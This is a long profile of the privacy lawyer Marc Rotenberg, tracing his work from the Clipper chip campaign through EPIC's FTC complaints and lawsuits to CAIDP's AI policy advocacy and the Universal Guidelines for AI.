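# Marc Rotenberg: from the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Center for AI and Digital Policy

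## Rotenberg's career and the legal tools he uses

Marc Rotenberg is an American lawyer who works on privacy and, more recently, on the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 1994 he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, which he led until April 2020. He then founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that he still runs as executive director. At EPIC he developed ways for a small group with no official power to push agencies and courts into protecting privacy, and at CAIDP he has applied those methods to AI.

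### From computing to the Clipper chip

Rotenberg studied social studies and computer science at Harvard, then law at Stanford. He then became counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Georgetown Law says he specialized in law and technology there. The job lasted one year, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, a profile on a website run by a conservative research group. In the 1980s he also started the Public Interest Computer Association, which taught non-profits about computers.

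He next ran the Washington office of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organization for people in computing who worried about its social effects. CPSR had about 2,000 members in early 1994 and took some pride in a 1990 campaign against Lotus Marketplace, a planned CD-ROM of data on American households that Lotus abandoned. Its next major campaign was over encryption.

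On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. Two government "escrow agents", later identified as the Treasury and the federal standards institute NIST, would hold the keys to every chip. Investigators with legal authorization could obtain the keys and listen to calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it, so most cryptographers could not test its strength. A federal advisory board on computer security criticized the plan in June 1993. In July, outside experts commissioned by NIST to conduct a review supported the plan, according to EPIC's archive on the dispute.

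CPSR sued under the Freedom of Information Act for Clipper's secret algorithm. It had already used the same law to obtain FBI documents relevant to the government's main argument, that strong encryption would defeat wiretaps. According to CPSR (1994), the documents showed that no FBI field office had reported this problem. The government adopted Clipper anyway on February 4, 1994, as a standard for its own use and a voluntary one for everyone else. Three days later CPSR opened a national campaign against it (CPSR, 1994), and Rotenberg called the decision a major blunder. An electronic petition drew more than 8,500 responses in under ten days and eventually more than 50,000, at a time when few people used the internet.

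EPIC came out of this campaign. Clipper made its founding urgent and probably determined the timing, but EPIC had a wider purpose. On February 11, 1994, CPSR was telling its members that EPIC would supply policy information on Clipper. EPIC formally launched on April 29, the date of CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994). EPIC's *New Electronic Privacy Group Formed* (1994) lists the chip first among the threats to privacy. Rotenberg also mentioned the sale of consumer data, the privacy of medical records and the Digital Telephony Proposal, a plan to make telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps.

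The new group had a staff of three: Rotenberg as director, David Sobel as legal counsel and David Banisar as policy analyst. It was formally a joint project of CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government, a civil liberties charity founded in 1974. But it looks very much like CPSR's Washington office under another name, since it used a CPSR e-mail address and the telephone number that Rotenberg's campaign had given reporters in February. CPSR later dropped out, and Congressional Digest's *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)* (2000) listed only the Fund as the group's parent. Clipper found few buyers, and the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998.

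Rotenberg has also taught at Georgetown Law since about 1990, mainly privacy law and open government, and he co-wrote casebooks on privacy. According to Georgetown, he has appeared before Congress more than 60 times.

### How the tools work

EPIC could use procedures that American law opens to outsiders, but it could not investigate a company, fine it or order it to stop anything.

The legal tool that matters most for the later AI cases relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, with a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The standard example is a company that promises in its privacy policy to keep data confidential, then sells it. A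 practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994. Deception is usually easier to prove because a company's conduct can be compared with its own statements. The unfairness test also covers companies that made no promises, but it requires showing injury, which can be hard in privacy cases.

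Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, but they can file a complaint with the FTC. In its complaints, EPIC set out what a company had done, argued that this was unfair or deceptive, and asked the agency to investigate and impose particular remedies, much as a plaintiff would in a lawsuit. But the FTC does not have to open a case, and if it does, the group that complained is not a party to it.

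When the FTC does pursue a company, the case usually ends in a consent order. The company accepts binding duties, typically for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. The agency publishes the proposed terms, takes public comments and then makes the order final. The order matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but a company that breaches an order faces civil penalties.

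In July 2019 EPIC filed a complaint with the FTC about security flaws in Zoom, the video-calling service, that it said exposed users to remote surveillance and unwanted video calls. In April 2020, when much of the country was working over Zoom, EPIC was still asking the agency's chairman to open an investigation. The FTC proposed a consent order later that year. According to EPIC's *Previous Top News* (2020), EPIC and other groups thought the order too weak on privacy and asked for a comprehensive privacy program, independent assessments open to the public, redress for users and limits on the use of children's data.

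It is unclear whether the complaint caused the order. Zoom's flaws were widely reported by the spring of 2020, and the FTC investigates in private, so outsiders can seldom tell what prompted an investigation. The same caution applies to Privacy Conference 2018's biography, *Marc Rotenberg*, which credits an EPIC complaint with producing the FTC's 2011 order against Facebook.

The Freedom of Information Act gives an outsider much more leverage. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses or stalls, the requester can sue, and a judge decides whether the exemption fits. EPIC used the Act this way to get records from the National Archives about Brett Kavanaugh's work in the Bush White House, before he became a judge. According to EPIC, the records showed that he had exchanged hundreds of e-mails with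 White House and Justice Department staff about a warrantless wiretapping program. The case was settled in spring 2020, and the government agreed to pay EPIC's attorney's fees. Such fee awards help make these lawsuits affordable for a small organization.

The Act authorizes suits only against federal agencies, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to use it against technology companies. A judge reminded a plaintiff of this limit in *Collins Lee v. U.S. Fed. Gov’t Legis* (2023), according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling. A request can obtain a company's documents only if an agency already holds them, and even then the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

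Standing is an obstacle in most other lawsuits. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Disapproval of a policy, however well founded, is not an injury. Even someone whose complaint an agency has rejected may face this objection. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024), a man sued the Federal Election Commission for dismissing his complaint and, in his view, ignoring his evidence. Election law expressly lets complainants bring such a suit, but the Commission still moved to dismiss it for lack of standing. The FTC Act contains no comparable right to sue. Records cases mostly avoid the problem because an agency injures a requester by wrongly withholding records.

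Someone without standing to sue can still file a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from a non-party about how the judges should decide a case. ICAP (2021), a litigation institute at Georgetown, describes its own briefs of this type as support for other people's litigation. That role is also a weakness, because the outsider chooses neither the case nor the facts, and judges may ignore the brief. But a brief is cheap compared with a lawsuit, and it puts an argument before a court while the court is making law. By Georgetown's count, Rotenberg has written more than 100 such briefs, thirty of them for the Supreme Court.

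### The departure from EPIC

On April 21, 2020, EPIC's board announced that Rotenberg was leaving. Anita Allen, who chaired the board and had written a privacy casebook with him, praised his contribution to the privacy movement and said "the time has come for new leadership". EPIC (2020) gave no more specific reason. Alan Butler, EPIC's general counsel, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor.

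The technology news site Protocol had already reported on a conflict inside the office, and the Benton Institute summarized its findings in *Employees say Marc Rotenberg put their health at risk*. Some employees were angry that Rotenberg had come to work and held meetings in March while awaiting a coronavirus test. They said he had endangered them and undercut EPIC's campaign against invasive coronavirus surveillance. In a memo to the staff and the board, Rotenberg acknowledged that he should have quarantined and told his colleagues about the test instead of working alongside them for two more days. Several of the roughly dozen staff members resigned, including his deputy, Mary Stone Ross. They had also just learned that EPIC was short of money, so the test may not have been their only grievance. Others wrote to the board asking for changes in how EPIC was managed.

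On the day Rotenberg left, Politico published a report by Cristiano Lima with a headline that, as cited by InfluenceWatch, placed his exit "amid coronavirus 'uprising'". The board's announcement did not make that connection.

In April 2021 Rotenberg sued Politico and Protocol over the coverage for libel and for disclosing private facts, among other claims. He argued that Protocol had falsely implied that he acted against medical advice, according to extracts from his complaint on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. *Rotenberg v. Politico LLC Dismissed on Jurisdictional Grounds*, a March 2023 post on the same blog, reported that Judge Tanya Chutkan dismissed the federal suit because Rotenberg and some of the people behind the two companies were all citizens of the District of Columbia. A federal court could have heard these claims only if the two sides had no such citizenship in common,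 so the court never considered his argument about Protocol.

### The founding of CAIDP

On July 1, 2020, ten weeks after Rotenberg left EPIC, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a Boston think tank led by the former Massachusetts governor and Democratic presidential candidate, announced that he would join it to launch a Center on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*, a profile from his time as president of EPIC, already lists him as a member of one of the institute's committees on AI standards. The new center's stated tasks were to promote an alliance of democracies on digital governance and to assess how individual countries were handling AI.

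For its first months, the center was a project of the institute. That autumn, Rotenberg signed *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work* as the center's director "at Michael Dukakis Institute". Politico still described him the same way in March 2021, in an article partly reproduced in the Boston Global Forum's *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CAIDP then became a separate non-profit corporation in Washington. It gives no date for the incorporation but says its federal tax-exempt status dates from December 20, 2021.

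This explains why sources give different founding years for CAIDP. Those that count from the launch in Boston, such as InfluenceWatch, give 2020. ICANNWiki's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* gives 2021, most likely because CAIDP began to operate independently that year. Rotenberg used 2020 from the start.

Merve Hickok is now CAIDP's president and policy director. Rotenberg is executive director and one of 14 board members. Georgetown's listing of him as president is out of date. The board also includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety; Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who writes on the global reach of European regulation; Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw work on AI ethics at UNESCO; and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organization that campaigns on AI.

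Foundations and individuals fund CAIDP. Its published donor list includes the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Minderoo Foundation and the Fund for Constitutional Government, which was EPIC's parent in 1994. Individual donors include the security expert Bruce Schneier and two of CAIDP's own board members, Ivan Fong and Len Kennedy. The list names no AI developer, although two donors are anonymous. Lucido's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, a profile drawn from tax filings, puts CAIDP's revenue at about $714,000 for the 2023 filing year, which is small for an organization that takes on some of the richest companies in the world.

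CAIDP relies heavily on people in training. Its first AI policy clinic had a handful of participants, and a later one drew more than 600 applicants. Participants go into research, policy or legal work, and the Legal Group is responsible for filing open government requests and friend-of-the-court briefs. In November 2022, CAIDP began a project that uses the Freedom of Information Act to track how the US government makes AI policy. In July 2026, it joined a brief defending a California law on the transparency of AI training data.

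CAIDP also filed complaints with the FTC, one against OpenAI in March 2023 and another that August about Zoom's use of machine learning. EPIC had filed a complaint about Zoom four years earlier, over a different issue.

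## How EPIC's complaints and lawsuits worked, and where they failed

Rotenberg worked out the form of these complaints at EPIC. The group looked for a product change that broke a promise to users and documented it with screenshots, company statements and press reports. It then drafted a Section 5 complaint that named the remedies it wanted. EPIC tried to file within days, while reporters were still covering the story, and sometimes recruited other groups to sign. Afterward, it kept up the pressure through Congress, records requests and the courts. This routine sometimes got companies placed under FTC orders, but EPIC could do very little when the agency failed to enforce one.

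### Google Buzz

On February 9, 2010, Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its e-mail service, Gmail. Users who signed in to Gmail saw two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". Buzz started whichever button they clicked, according to EPIC's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*. It picked a list of people for each user to follow, based on whom the user e-mailed and chatted with most. Once the user created a profile, anyone could see the list and work out who the user's closest correspondents were.

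EPIC filed its complaint on February 16, a week after the launch. Most of its 55 numbered paragraphs describe what users saw on each screen, how they could hide their lists and who might be harmed. One blogger had written that her third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband, who could now see comments she had meant for her boyfriend. A Texas lawyer worried about confidential relationships, and the writer Evgeny Morozov worried about activists in authoritarian countries.

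The legal analysis is only seven paragraphs long, and it states the tests for unfairness and deception but hardly applies them to Buzz. EPIC probably copied much of it from an earlier complaint, because it refers back to notes 112 and 113 in a document that has 60 notes. This reuse helps explain how Rotenberg and two colleagues could file within a week. They asked the FTC to require Google to make Buzz opt-in, stop using private address books to build social networks, and let users accept or reject followers.

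The press responded at once. EPIC's archive page *In re Google Buzz* lists more than 20 news items from the day of the filing and the day after. The page also attributes the complaint to EPIC and a coalition of consumer organizations, but only EPIC signed it.

Google had already changed Buzz twice before EPIC filed its complaint, so the complaint did not prompt those changes. On February 11 Google made the lists easier to hide, and on February 13 it replaced automatic following with suggestions. The Associated Press's *Privacy group files FTC complaint on Google Buzz* (2010) reported that the company was responding to growing privacy concerns. EPIC argued that the changes were inadequate, partly because users still had to block unwanted followers themselves.

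EPIC's original complaint asserted that Buzz contradicted Google's privacy policy but did not quote the policy. EPIC's *Supplemental Materials in Support of Pending Complaint and Request for Injunction*, filed soon after, quoted the Gmail privacy notice, in which Google said it used contact lists "in order to provide the service to you". EPIC argued that the service was e-mail, so using the lists for a social network broke the promise. This gave the FTC a much clearer deception claim.

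According to EPIC (2010), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau replied that the complaint "raises interesting issues". Such letters did not reliably indicate what the agency would do. A year earlier, EPIC had received a similar letter the day after it complained about Google's cloud computing services, but the FTC had still announced no formal action by the time Buzz appeared. EPIC also had help from Congress. According to The Next Web's *Congress Calls For Google Buzz Investigation* (2010), eleven members of the House wrote to the FTC's chairman about Buzz in March 2010 and warned that the service could expose journalists' sources.

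On March 30, 2011, the FTC announced a settlement with Google. The FTC charged that Google had promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose, then used Gmail data for Buzz without asking. It also charged that some people who clicked "Nah" to decline Buzz were enrolled in parts of it anyway. Google agreed to run a comprehensive privacy program, the first the FTC had required in a settlement, and to have outsiders audit its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

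The terms covered all of Google's products. Google also had to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties in ways that went against its earlier promises. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch questioned this rule in a statement published with the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011). He wrote that Google had never promised to make people opt in, and he wondered whether the company had accepted the rule hoping the agency would use it against competitors. The order became final on October 13, 2011.

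In its announcement, the FTC noted that EPIC had filed a complaint about Buzz shortly after the launch, but it did not say that it had opened the investigation because of EPIC. It also noted that Google had received thousands of complaints from consumers.

The FTC's case is mixed evidence of EPIC's influence. The central charge closely resembles the argument in EPIC's supplement, although the FTC quoted a different Google policy. But the agency also brought a charge that EPIC had not made, about transfers of European data, and imposed a privacy program that EPIC had not requested. EPIC probably helped get the agency's attention and may have supplied part of its legal theory.

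EPIC has sometimes claimed more than this sort of evidence supports. In the Buzz complaint, it credited itself with the $15 million that the data broker ChoicePoint had paid in an FTC settlement. EPIC had complained that ChoicePoint's products got around credit reporting law, but the settlement, judging by the title of the FTC announcement that EPIC cited, concerned a data security breach.

### The attempt to enforce the Google order

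On January 24, 2012, three months after the order became final, Google announced that on March 1 it would start combining what it knew about each user across more than 60 services. EPIC saw this as a clear violation of the order and sued the FTC on February 8 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel agencies to take actions the law requires. EPIC argued that the FTC had a duty to enforce its own order and should do so before March 1. The FTC replied that the suit "flouts controlling precedent" (FTC 2012).

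Judge Amy Berman Jackson agreed with the agency and dismissed the case on February 24. Her opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2012) relies on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case in which prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to take action over the drugs used in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency is better placed than a court to weigh its chances of winning, its resources and its other priorities. Judges can step in if Congress has set guidelines for how the agency must use its enforcement powers.

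EPIC thought that Congress had required the FTC to sue. Under the FTC Act, anyone who violates a final order "shall forfeit and pay" a penalty, and "shall" normally creates a duty. Jackson agreed about "shall" but said that EPIC had overlooked the verb's subject, because the sentence requires the violator to pay and does not require the FTC to sue. The consent order did not help EPIC either, because it imposed duties only on Google.

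EPIC had also sued before Google's new policy took effect and, as it conceded, without first asking the FTC to act. It appealed within hours and lost again on March 5. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012), a brief order, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found the answer so clear that they ruled without a full hearing.

No court decided whether Google had broken the order. Jackson expressly left the question open, saying that the concerns of EPIC and others "may well be legitimate". Privacy advocates disagreed about whether it had. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another Washington advocacy group, was not convinced, according to E-Commerce Times' *EPIC Pushes FTC To Get In The Ring With Google*. He read the settlement as mainly about sharing data with third parties, while Google was combining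 data it already held. That is a serious objection to EPIC's claim about consent, but EPIC also accused Google of misrepresentation and of failing to run a proper privacy program.

The order did have some effect when the FTC chose to enforce it. In August 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

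### Facebook

EPIC's complaint against Facebook took longer to produce a result and had more support. EPIC filed it on December 17, 2009, with at least nine other groups, including the American Library Association and the Consumer Federation of America. According to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*, EPIC argued that Facebook had acted unfairly by forcing users to disclose information and that its policies on outside app developers were deceptive.

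The FTC announced a settlement with Facebook on November 29, 2011, and again mentioned the complaint from EPIC and its allies. The FTC's own eight-count complaint charged, among other things, that Facebook had made private friend lists public without warning and had given advertisers personal information after promising not to. Facebook accepted a privacy program and 20 years of outside audits, much as Google had. EPIC wanted the FTC to go further and restore users' 2009 privacy settings, publish the audits and restrict facial recognition. The order became final in 2012, so sources date it to either 2011 or 2012.

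In a count that proved especially important later, the FTC said that apps could still access information users had limited to "Friends Only" if those users' friends used the apps. In March 2018, news broke that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, up to 87 million by Facebook's count. The data came from a personality quiz app that collected information about quiz takers and their friends.

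EPIC argued that the FTC could have prevented this by enforcing the order. The argument has some merit, because the government itself later alleged that Facebook had continued to give developers the data of users' friends after accepting the order. By EPIC's account, the FTC had brought no enforcement action against the company in that time. But the app collected its data only about two years after the order became final, and it is hard to know whether a case would have stopped it in time.

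Records requests were more productive. EPIC obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 audit, in which the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls to be working with "sufficient effectiveness". PwC had prepared it after the Cambridge Analytica leak, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. EPIC told Congress in April 2018 that the FTC had failed to review the audits. In e-mails that EPIC obtained that October, however, the FTC complained that the 2015 audit did not demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the effects of its acquisitions on privacy. The agency had evidently read at least some of the audits.

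EPIC's records lawsuit also revealed 26,000 complaints about Facebook, which EPIC described as "pending" at the FTC. By September 2019, EPIC's count had passed 29,000. The FTC enters consumer complaints into a database for law enforcement and does not open a case for each one, so the number is probably a better measure of public anger than of unfinished investigations.

On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the order. Rotenberg called this "too little, too late" and said that Congress should create a data protection agency. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. EPIC thought the penalty was too small and complained that Facebook could collect and use personal data much as before. The settlement also released Facebook from all Section 5 consumer protection claims that the FTC knew about before June 12, 2019.

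The FTC had a reasonable case for settling. The penalty was about 30 times the agency's previous record of $168 million and nearly a quarter of Facebook's after-tax profit for 2018. The government doubted it could have won more at trial. FTC (2019) also emphasized structural changes to hold the company accountable for its privacy decisions. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive had to certify compliance regularly, at the risk of civil or criminal penalties for false statements.

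Two days after the announcement, EPIC asked to join the court case as a party to oppose the settlement. It argued that the release would wipe out its complaints and that the FTC had denied the public a chance to comment. The Justice Department answered that EPIC was trying to put itself "in the government's shoes", according to MediaPost's *Facebook, Feds Oppose EPIC's Attempt To Intervene In $5B Privacy Settlement*.

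Judge Timothy Kelly turned EPIC down in *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* on April 23, 2020, two days after EPIC's board announced Rotenberg's departure. He wrote that anyone may submit a complaint to the FTC, "But that is the end of the avenue of redress".

EPIC relied on a 2015 ruling that allowed the animal rights group PETA to sue the Department of Agriculture. The department had refused to apply its animal welfare rules to birds, so PETA could not usefully complain about their treatment and lost the inspection reports that its complaints would have produced. Kelly thought EPIC's position was quite different because the FTC had accepted and resolved its complaints, and EPIC's disappointment with the result was not an injury. The claim about public comment failed because the FTC was reopening an old order, and its rules require public comment only on new ones.

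Kelly did let EPIC file a friend-of-the-court brief, and he approved the settlement the same day. He called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that he might have chosen different remedies, but he felt bound to defer to the government. He warned that he might be less deferential if the FTC accused Facebook again. He also wrote that the allegations and some of the outside briefs raised doubts about whether the laws on personal data were adequate, which he considered a problem largely for Congress. EPIC reported this as a comment on its own arguments, which is more than Kelly's wording supports.

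### Suing the government

EPIC did better in court when the law gave it a right of its own, such as a right to see records or comment on a proposed rule. A judge can enforce such a right without deciding how much privacy people should have. A claim of privacy harm often fails on standing, and if it survives, the judge may have to weigh the harm against an interest such as airport security. In the Facebook dispute, for example, Kelly let the company join EPIC's lawsuit for the unredacted audits in August 2019, where its own confidential business information was at stake. EPIC had nothing comparable at stake in Facebook's settlement.

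In *EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), EPIC challenged both the way the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had adopted body scanners and the scans themselves. The TSA had begun to use the scanners, which see through clothing, as a main method of screening airline passengers. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the TSA should first have announced the rule and invited public comment. But it rejected EPIC's argument that the scans were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, since they helped detect explosives and passengers could choose a pat-down instead. The court let the TSA keep using the scanners while it corrected its mistake. The agency did not ask for comments until 2013, and its final rule in 2016 kept the scanners.

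Procedural claims could fail too. In 2017 President Trump's commission on election integrity asked the states for voter records. EPIC sued because the commission had not published a privacy impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the E-Government Act of 2002 requires before agencies begin certain collections of personal data. In December the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPIC lacked standing because Congress meant the requirement to protect the people whose data the government was collecting, in this case voters, and EPIC was not a voter. The court also found that EPIC could not show that the missing assessment had damaged its work. The judges wrote that EPIC "cannot ground organizational injury on a non-existent interest", a line that *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* later quoted. Trump dissolved the commission in January 2018, before the case went any further.

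EPIC did much better against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which met in private. EPIC asked for its records and for access to its meetings, then sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that EPIC had a right to request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. He found that the commission was an agency under the act because Congress had set it up as an independent establishment within the executive branch.

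The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which must hold open meetings under a separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McFadden saw no reason the commission could not be both. On June 1, 2020, about six weeks after Rotenberg left EPIC, he ruled that it had to hold open meetings and make its papers public. The commission still had nine months of work before its final report.

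## How privacy principles became proposals for AI

EPIC won access to the AI commission's records and meetings because Congress had already made that access a legal right. American law gave people few comparable rights over automated decisions, so Rotenberg proposed some, modeled on privacy law.

### From records to algorithms

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department, chaired by the RAND Corporation computer scientist Willis Ware, published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. The report's five rules became known as the fair information practices. An organization may not keep a system of personal records secret. People must be able to find out what their records contain and how the organization uses them, correct mistakes, and stop it from using the information for a new purpose without their consent. The organization must make sure the data are reliable enough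 for the intended use and guard against misuse. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies but not private companies.

Suppose a company buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. Under the 1973 rules, an applicant who scored 58 could see her file and correct an entry that listed two years of unemployment instead of one. But the rules did not clearly entitle her to know how many points she lost for the gap, or why the software counted it.

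Rotenberg called for algorithmic transparency, a person's right to know the basis of an automated decision about them. At a 2014 forum in Tokyo of the OECD, a policy organization of mostly rich democracies, he urged democratic countries to establish this right. The next year, at a UNESCO event in Paris, he said that "knowledge of the algorithm is a fundamental right, a human right". Both remarks appear in CAIDP's *Commentaries*, a list of his writings and speeches. The Paris remark was more a demand than a description of the law. A 1995 European directive let people ask for the logic behind some automated decisions about them, but the United States had no general equivalent.

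EPIC also pursued the idea in court. EPIC (2019) told Massachusetts legislators, who were considering a state commission on automated decisions, that it had successfully sued US Customs and Border Protection for documents on the secret tools that assign "risk assessments" to travelers. A lawsuit like this can show the public how an agency's system works, but it does not by itself give a traveler the reasons for her own score.

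### The Universal Guidelines for AI

Rotenberg helped draft a fuller statement. The Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC had set up in 1996, published it in Brussels on October 23, 2018, and the drafters announced it at the annual conference of the world's privacy regulators. *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a call for signatures from CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the OECD, named the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 as the main reference.

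The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two prohibitions. The split between individuals with rights and institutions with duties follows the fair information practices. For the hiring software, the twelve principles would mean roughly this:

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
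| Right to transparency | The applicant can learn which factors lowered her score and how the software combined them. |
| Right to human determination | A person makes the final decision on her application. |
| Identification | The public can find out which institution is responsible for the software. |
| Fairness | The company makes sure the score does not discriminate, for example by penalizing career breaks that mostly women take. |
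| Assessment and accountability | The company weighs the software's purpose, benefits and risks before using it, and answers for the rejections. |
| Accuracy, reliability and validity | Similar applications get similar scores, and the scores have something to do with performance in the job. |
| Data quality | The company knows where the data came from and whether they are relevant. |
| Public safety | Nothing, because the software controls no physical device. |
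| Cybersecurity | The company protects the software against attackers, who might alter scores. |
| Ban on secret profiling | The company cannot keep the scoring system hidden from applicants. |
| Ban on unitary scoring | Nothing for a private company. A national government could not give every citizen a general-purpose score for employers to consult. |
| Termination | The company shuts the software down if people can no longer control it. |

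The ban on secret profiling, the data quality duty and the right to transparency all closely resemble parts of the 1973 rules. But the Guidelines include no right to correct a record and no rule against using data for a new purpose. If the applicant discovered that the software had misread her work history, she would have no stated right to make the company fix it. The Guidelines may leave those matters to existing privacy law, and the accuracy duty partly addresses them.

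The Guidelines go furthest beyond records law in addressing whether a system should operate at all. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice described that decision as a central purpose of the assessment duty, under which an institution that finds substantial risks should abandon the project.

The memorandum also conceded a good deal. It accepted that a person may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, though it still called for an explanation to be possible. It stated that all automated systems reflect bias and offered no simple test for when that bias becomes unfair. Since nobody can approve every move of a self-driving car in advance, it interpreted the right to human determination as requiring a human assessment after a system fails. An employer could use that interpretation to let software reject applicants and have someone review only the complaints, which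 is much less than the right seems to promise.

The wording had also changed over the previous weeks. A September draft on EPIC's website barred governments from keeping any "score on its citizens or residents". The final text bars only a general-purpose score, so a tax office could still rate returns for risk of fraud. The draft required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control". The final text requires this only once control "is no longer possible", which is a weaker safeguard because shutting the system down may be difficult by then. On public safety, the final text is stronger than the draft because it adds a duty to install safety controls.

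The Guidelines are not binding, but they were meant for governments to adopt in national law and international agreements. On October 26, three days after publication, EPIC (2018) included the full list in its comments to the National Science Foundation on the government's AI research plan. CSISAC planned to propose them as a reference for the OECD's work on AI. Rotenberg also sat on the OECD's expert group on AI, where he could press his views more directly.

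### The Blueprint and "Fair AI Practices"

In the fall of 2021, two of President Biden's top science advisers, Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, called for a bill of rights for AI. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) took up the proposal in early November in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*. CAIDP sent the White House a statement of support in May 2022. It also filed a Freedom of Information Act request about the project, much as EPIC would have done.

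The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Under its five principles, as summarized in a news report quoted by Mind Matters (2022), the company with the hiring software would have to make sure the software was safe and effective, prevent discrimination, protect applicants' data, and tell applicants that software was scoring them and how this could affect them. It would also have to let them opt out and deal with a person "where appropriate". That phrase gives the company more discretion than the Guidelines do, at least as the Guidelines are worded.

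Rotenberg responded on October 12 with "Fair AI Practices", a post on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. The print version, in Rotenberg and Roschelle's *Making AI Fair, and How to Use It* (2022), opens by describing a new technology that agencies might use to make automated decisions about Americans. Reporters document abuses, experts raise concerns about fairness, Congress holds hearings and a federal agency starts a review. Rotenberg's argument is that this description fits 1973 as well as 2022. He wrote that the 1973 practices allocated rights and responsibilities for personal data, that the Blueprint did the same for AI, and that "the similarities are striking". He thought the Blueprint could become the foundation of American AI policy.

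Rotenberg was not a neutral judge, because he had campaigned for the Blueprint for almost a year. The comparison with the 1973 report is good on how the two texts came about but weaker on what they led to. Congress passed the Privacy Act the year after the 1973 report, while the Blueprint was not binding and no comparable statute followed it. Rotenberg acknowledged its limits at the time, calling it "impressive" but "clearly a starting point" in remarks to MIT Technology Review that CompTIA, an industry association, carried on its discussion site.

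Principles like these gained some force inside the government. Under Biden, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo that set minimum practices for AI and required them to stop using any system for which they could not meet those practices. Friedler (2026) calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn the broad principles of executive orders into instructions specific enough for agencies to follow. The Trump administration replaced the memo but kept much of its substance, including the requirement to stop using noncompliant systems. CAIDP had pressed the budget office to write AI rules, but that does not show that its advocacy shaped the memo. Like the Privacy Act, these rules cover federal agencies, so they would not help an applicant rejected by a private company's software.

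### Books, clinics and rankings

Rotenberg also spreads principles by publishing and teaching them. At EPIC he edited the *Privacy Law Sourcebook*, which gathered the main privacy statutes and international agreements in one volume. Besides Allen, his co-authors on the privacy casebooks were Emilio Cividanes, Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove, according to Georgetown Law. The *AI Policy Sourcebook* does the same for AI as the earlier sourcebook did for privacy. He was editing it by 2020, and CAIDP published an edition in 2025. It is convenient for lawyers and officials, and it also shows them the Universal Guidelines alongside texts that governments have adopted. An AI casebook, *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, was due from West Academic in 2025.

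Rotenberg's teaching has also expanded from privacy to AI. At Georgetown, he teaches a course on applications of AI systems alongside his privacy classes. CAIDP's policy clinics train far more people, and the trainees help produce the center's largest publication, the AI and Democratic Values Index.

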